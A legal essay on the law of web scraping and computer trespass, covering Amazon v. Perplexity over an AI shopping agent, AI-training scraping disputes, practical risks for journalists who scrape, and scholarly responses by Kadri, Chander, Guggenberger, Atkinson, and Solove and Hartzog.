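In 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to decide who accesses a website when an AI agent shops there for a customer. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can search Amazon and place orders in the customer's account. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon.

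Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize this. Perplexity declined to label Comet's requests in a way that would let Amazon recognize and block them, and Amazon sued in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. She found that the customer's permission did not replace Amazon's, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. Her reasoning was close to that in *Power Ventures*.

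The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person. They considered the assistant a tool, so the customer using it was the one who accessed Amazon. They added that Amazon's theory might make the customers themselves criminals. They distinguished *Power Ventures*, in which the court had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. They read California's statute the same way, even though it is broader.

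The judges kept the ruling narrow, stating that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left tort claims open and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what that means for the customers, who may now be the people Amazon has to sue.

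Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026), but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint relying on contract law, in which it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, whose users saw a notice that the agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and apparently stores customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

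Kadri's rule would probably have been less favorable to Perplexity than the Ninth Circuit's decision was. Under his test, Amazon's product pages are public because anyone can read them or open an account, but a customer's order history and saved addresses are private. Trespass law would still apply to that private area, and the rule doesn't settle whether the customer's permission is enough to authorize access.

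Disputes over scraping for AI training have often been about copyright. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, so it doesn't settle whether a company may access a website against the owner's wishes. Reddit raised that question when it sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract and trespass to chattels, among other claims. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had accessed its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. Kadri's rule would defeat the trespass claim because Reddit is open to everyone, but it would leave the contract claim. The rule would therefore give a company collecting training data the same protection as a reporter.

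### A journalist or researcher who scrapes today

The risk is lowest for a reporter who reads public pages while logged out, at a pace that puts no noticeable load on the server. In the western states, *hiQ* makes a CFAA claim unlikely to succeed. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow it, and some could still hold that a written refusal makes access unauthorized. Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to bring CFAA charges merely because someone violated a website's terms. The policy is firmer than the wording that worried Judge Bates, but the department can change it, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors.

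Trespass to chattels shouldn't be a serious threat to a reporter whose scraping doesn't harm the server. Contract claims are less predictable. *Meta v. Bright Data* helps a reporter who has no account or has closed it, but a letter from the platform may weaken that defense by giving the reporter notice of the terms. Copyright law generally permits copying facts such as prices, but republishing photographs or long passages of text is riskier.

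Collecting data while logged in is much riskier. A reporter who creates an account has usually accepted the site's terms, and fake profiles were one of the breaches that hiQ lost on. *Sandvig* suggests that using a false name is not a crime under the CFAA, but it is only one district judge's decision. The risk remains even when accounts are free. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by inducing another company to enter the part of Ryanair's website behind a login. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025, but only because Ryanair had not proved the required $5,000 of loss. Kadri's rule could have mattered in this case, since anyone could open a Ryanair account.

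Researchers can sometimes avoid logging in by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records what they see. *Amazon v. Perplexity* strengthens the argument that the volunteers, not the researchers, access the platform. But the volunteers have accepted the platform's terms, so the risk of a contract claim may shift to them. Platforms can also retaliate without suing. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political ads from volunteers. Kadri's rule would not have prevented this, because Facebook did not need a court to close the accounts.

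## Responses from legal scholars

Kadri's 2025 curriculum vitae lists one published response to *Digital Gatekeepers*, by the law professor Anupam Chander, and none to *Platforms as Blackacres*. Nikolas Guggenberger of the University of Houston cites both works in a 2026 article. Where he cites *Platforms as Blackacres*, he describes how computer-trespass law turns websites into property and does not discuss the First Amendment. These scholars, and others who write about scraping, mostly address the policy question of how much power a website's owner should have to keep people out.

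### The policy argument in *Digital Gatekeepers*

Kadri wrote *Digital Gatekeepers* for Congress and largely left the Constitution aside, though he says in a note that the First Amendment probably requires the results in *hiQ* and *Sandvig*. He argues that gatekeeper rights let platforms set policy on competition, innovation, research and privacy, and that their own interests make them a poor choice to set it, though he doesn't claim that they always set bad policy.

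Kadri's best example on competition is Autoslash, a start-up that monitored rental-car prices and reportedly saved its customers about 25 percent. One by one, the major rental agencies sought to keep their cars off the service. Autoslash couldn't risk continuing without their approval, even though the prices were freely available online. Kadri also cites an Israeli law that made grocery stores share digitized prices, after which prices fell by about 5 percent. This is evidence that shoppers benefit from open data, but the law forced stores to disclose their prices, while limiting trespass law would only let people collect what stores had already put online.

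On innovation, Kadri discusses Gobo, a tool that the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gobo combined users' social media feeds and let them adjust the results with sliders, for example to see more posts from women. Facebook allowed Gobo to show only some posts from public pages. Zuckerman expected a lawsuit if Gobo displayed users' own Facebook feeds, and said he was looking forward to it. Kadri thinks a start-up without a university's lawyers would be more likely to give up.

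Several of Kadri's research examples would have embarrassed a platform. One study found that Airbnb hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Another found that 378 of 396 posts on a "revenge pornography" site depicted women. Both relied on scraping public pages. A website owner might want to block such research, but the researchers finished these studies, so they don't show that the law has blocked any. Pete Warden's experience is better evidence of the law's effect. After he collected data from 210 million public Facebook profiles, Facebook threatened to sue and demanded that he delete the data. Facebook shares data with researchers it selects, but Kadri worries that they will adjust their work to keep their access.

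Kadri objects that platforms can enforce privacy rules against other people that they don't apply to themselves. LinkedIn invoked its members' privacy to oppose hiQ's scraping while sending recruiters alerts when particular members changed their profiles. Kadri also discusses two former Twitter employees whom prosecutors accused of helping Saudi Arabia identify dissidents. They had accessed more than 6,000 accounts, but prosecutors didn't charge them under the CFAA. Kadri suggests that, as insiders, they may have been "authorized" to look.

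Kadri makes three proposals. The first is that Congress should amend the CFAA so that it no longer covers publicly accessible websites. One version he favors, from Granick, would require a technical barrier to "effectively control access" before bypassing it could be a crime.

Kadri also argues that Congress should require large platforms to work with outside services, which is known as interoperability. He starts from the ACCESS Act, a bipartisan 2019 bill covering platforms with 100 million monthly users. Under the bill, users could move their data to a competitor or appoint a registered company to manage their accounts. The platform could block that company only if the company repeatedly facilitated fraud or other malicious activity. Kadri would also protect such services from other laws that platforms might use to stop them, including trespass to chattels.

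Kadri's last proposal is a privacy law that regulates harmful collection and use of data, including data that anyone can see. His example is Clearview AI, which scraped more than 3 billion photos from platforms such as Facebook and YouTube and sold facial recognition to companies and police departments. Police can upload a picture from a surveillance camera and find the person's name and social media accounts.

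Kadri says these proposals address his concerns only if Congress pursues them together. This is a problem for *Platforms as Blackacres* because a court that accepted its argument could remove trespass liability but not write the privacy law. Until a legislature acted, Clearview would benefit from the ruling as much as a newspaper would.

### Chander and Cambridge Analytica

In *Storming Zuckerberg's Castle* (2021), Chander agrees with much of *Digital Gatekeepers*. He finds Kadri more persuasive than Epstein, whose approach he thinks would require endless negotiations over access. His main reservation is that it is hard to say exactly where a platform's power should end, even if Congress exempts public websites.

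Chander uses *Power Ventures* as an example. The company had offered $100 to users who signed up 100 friends, and it used their Facebook accounts to send the friends invitations. Chander says this looks like competition people should want, since users at least get paid. But people who had never dealt with Power Ventures also received its advertising. Kadri's distinction between public and private websites doesn't settle that dispute, because the accounts were private and their owners had consented.

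Chander's larger concern is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered an app through Facebook that gathered information about its 250,000 to 270,000 users and their Facebook friends. Kogan passed the data to a company affiliated with Cambridge Analytica, which tried to use it to target advertising in the 2016 presidential election. Chander doubts that the targeting worked. Facebook still paid $5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, and $100 million to settle with the securities regulator.

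Chander concludes that Facebook has a reason to be cautious about sharing data besides wanting to avoid criticism. That is fair, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal has little bearing on scraping public websites, because Kogan got the data through an app that Facebook had allowed onto its platform. The warning applies mainly to Kadri's interoperability proposal, under which one person's consent could again expose their friends' data. The scandal also supports Kadri's distrust of platforms, because Facebook's terms prohibited Kogan from passing on the data but Facebook failed to enforce them.

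One way to reduce a platform's risk is to protect it from liability when it shares data as the law requires. Chander discusses a proposal by Nathaniel Persily of Stanford that would require platforms with at least 40 million monthly users to share data with vetted researchers. A platform that followed the FTC's rules would be immune from American lawsuits over sharing that data.

The immunity would not protect a company from claims under foreign law. A database may hold information about people in many countries, and a transfer that one country requires may be illegal in another. Companies might even have to collect more personal information to find out which country's law covers each user. Chander's point is mainly about compelled sharing, but a scraper that copies profiles from several countries could face the same problem, because an American First Amendment ruling would not protect it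 from European privacy law.

### Guggenberger on property and concentration

Guggenberger (2026), in *The Platform-Property Paradox*, argues that property-like rights are a major reason a few companies dominate digital markets. Social networks become more useful as more people join. If a platform can legally shut out competitors, it captures much of the value its users create, and new services struggle to catch up. He argues that property, which is supposed to give people independence and divide the economy into manageable parts, instead leaves businesses in digital markets dependent on a few companies whose failures affect everybody.

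Guggenberger uses email to show that a large network does not have to belong to one company, contrary to the usual explanation that networks naturally produce dominant firms. Email also becomes more useful as more people join, but it has no single owner because anyone can run a compatible service. The example doesn't show how much computer-trespass law contributed to the dominance of Facebook or Amazon, and Guggenberger himself says that the cost of data centers, access to capital and advantages in data also matter.

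He describes trespass and anti-hacking law as one of five legal protections that work together. The others are terms of service, intellectual property and trade secrets, privacy laws based on consent, and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. He draws on Kadri in discussing trespass and thinks computer-trespass law remains important after *Van Buren*. He notes that courts have not settled which websites count as public, and cites a 2023 decision in which a Pennsylvania appeals court declined to apply *Van Buren*'s reasoning to the state's anti-hacking statute. A constitutional rule like Kadri's would also apply to state statutes like this one.

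Guggenberger's remedies go further than Kadri's because they cover contracts. He would have courts refuse to enforce a dominant platform's ban on scraping if the ban mainly protects the platform's market position, much as some states refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. He would also generally replace injunctions with compensation, so a competitor could scrape a dominant platform's data over its objection but would have to pay for proven harm such as server costs.

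These remedies would help a price-comparison service more than a journalist. If Amazon bans scraping to avoid an embarrassing story, it may be protecting its reputation rather than its market position, so a court might still enforce the ban. Guggenberger also admits that some new services need to exclude outsiders. Snapchat, for example, could not have promised disappearing messages if it had been forced to connect with services that kept them.

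He cites Nicholas Nugent's *The Unpropertied Internet* for the contrary view that the internet is still "unpropertied". But he also quotes Nugent's remark that "an online society is fundamentally a permissioned society", which fits his own account of dependence on platforms. The two scholars may disagree less than the citation suggests, because whether the internet has too much property or too little depends partly on whose position is being described. Amazon, for example, has a good deal of power to remove a shopkeeper who sells through it, and the shopkeeper has no property right to stay.

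### Atkinson's case for excluding scrapers

In *In the Mood to Exclude* (2025), David Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that courts should give website owners more power to exclude people. He focuses on companies that scrape websites for generative AI, and counts more than 80 lawsuits against them, nearly all over scraped content. Because copyright law often blocks other claims, these cases usually depend on fair use, and a company that wins on fair use can copy as much as it likes. Atkinson thinks courts should first ask whether the company was entitled to enter the website.

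Atkinson distinguishes a website from its content. He argues that the website itself, including its domain name and server resources, is personal property that only one party can control. This is his answer to critics who say that scraping takes nothing from the owner because copying an article leaves the original where it was. He compares a website to a backpack, whose owner may let friends look inside without giving strangers permission to open it and copy a poem. He acknowledges in a note that lawyers disagree about whether searching a bag is a trespass if it does no harm.

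Atkinson also argues that AI scrapers cause harm. The *Restatement* recognizes a loss of value as well as physical damage. A recipe site that relies on advertising loses value if people read its recipes in a chatbot's answer and stop visiting. He says older scrapers may not have threatened a website's survival, but AI companies can, because people increasingly use their products instead of visiting the sources.

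Under his proposal, a company would commit a tort if it bypassed adequate technical barriers. He considers the bot-blocking service Cloudflare adequate but not a login pop-up. He doesn't think an owner should lose protection because a sophisticated bot got through, any more than a homeowner should because a burglar found an open window. The proposal covers only trespass to chattels. He expressly excludes the CFAA and does not want to make scraping a crime.

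This is a stronger case for exclusion than the one in *eBay*, because it doesn't depend on predicting that many small burdens will eventually slow a server. It also avoids the objection that a website owner can ban scraping just by saying so. But it would be hard to reconcile with *Hamidi*'s requirement of harm to the computer itself, because the recipe site's loss comes from what the AI company does with the recipes, not from the bot's visit. A rival cookbook writer who read the site and published similar recipes might take away just as many readers without trespassing.

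The evidence of lost traffic also applies better to bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions than to bots that collect training data. The link between a bot's visit and a lost reader is fairly direct when a chatbot answers from the page it has just fetched, but harder to trace when the page was one of billions used to train a model. Atkinson notes that about a fifth of AI companies' bots fetch information to answer a user's question, while most scraping is for training.

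Atkinson's tort and Kadri's rule would lead to different results for any news site that people can read freely but that uses Cloudflare to stop bots. Atkinson would let the publisher sue a company that evaded the block, while Kadri would let the publisher block bots but not sue over the evasion.

Atkinson's idea of harm could also hurt the journalists Kadri wants to protect. An exposé based on scraped prices might lower a shopping site's value by driving customers away. Judge Breyer refused to let X recover a similar loss from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A court adopting Atkinson's tort would need to treat losing visitors to a substitute for the website as harm, but not losing them because of criticism.

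### Can public information still be private?

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two privacy scholars, focus more on the people whose data a scraper takes than on the website's owner. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), they argue that scraping personal data, even when the data are public, conflicts with basic privacy principles such as consent and limits on the purposes for which a company uses data. For example, an engineer may post her work history on LinkedIn so that employers can find her, but doing so does not mean she has agreed to let hiQ predict for her current employer whether she is likely to be recruited away.

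Solove and Hartzog do not think property law is a good way to protect an engineer whose LinkedIn profile is scraped. Atkinson quotes their objection that "property analogies break down" because many people can hold the same personal data at once. Another problem is that the website's owner may want to sell the data. Atkinson's tort would help LinkedIn stop a scraper, but it would not help the engineer if LinkedIn licensed her profile to the same company.

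Kadri agrees that public information can still deserve protection. He quotes danah boyd, who studies social media, on the difference between noticing other people in a locker room and staring at them as they undress. He also cites Hartzog's earlier work on obscurity, the practical privacy people have when nobody connects scattered facts about them. He therefore wants Congress to regulate data collection directly and apply the rules to platforms as well as scrapers.

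Solove and Hartzog disagree with Kadri about how much collection is harmful. Their principles apply whenever a scraper takes personal data, whatever the scraper plans to do with it. Kadri asks lawmakers to identify particular harms, because assuming that collecting data is generally harmful would give platforms an excuse to block research that threatens nobody's privacy. Neither side would see a privacy problem in a bot that records the price of a toaster. Collecting the names and photographs of Airbnb hosts to study discrimination does raise one, and Kadri's approach is more likely to permit the study.

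His constitutional argument could, however, make his privacy law harder to defend. If the First Amendment protects gathering information from open websites, Clearview could claim that protection for the photographs it scraped. Kadri could answer that a privacy law is different because a legislature, rather than a platform, has identified a harm. That answer is fairly strong for a law limited to facial recognition, but weaker for one that requires consent before anyone copies personal data, which would also cover a reporter collecting a politician's public posts.
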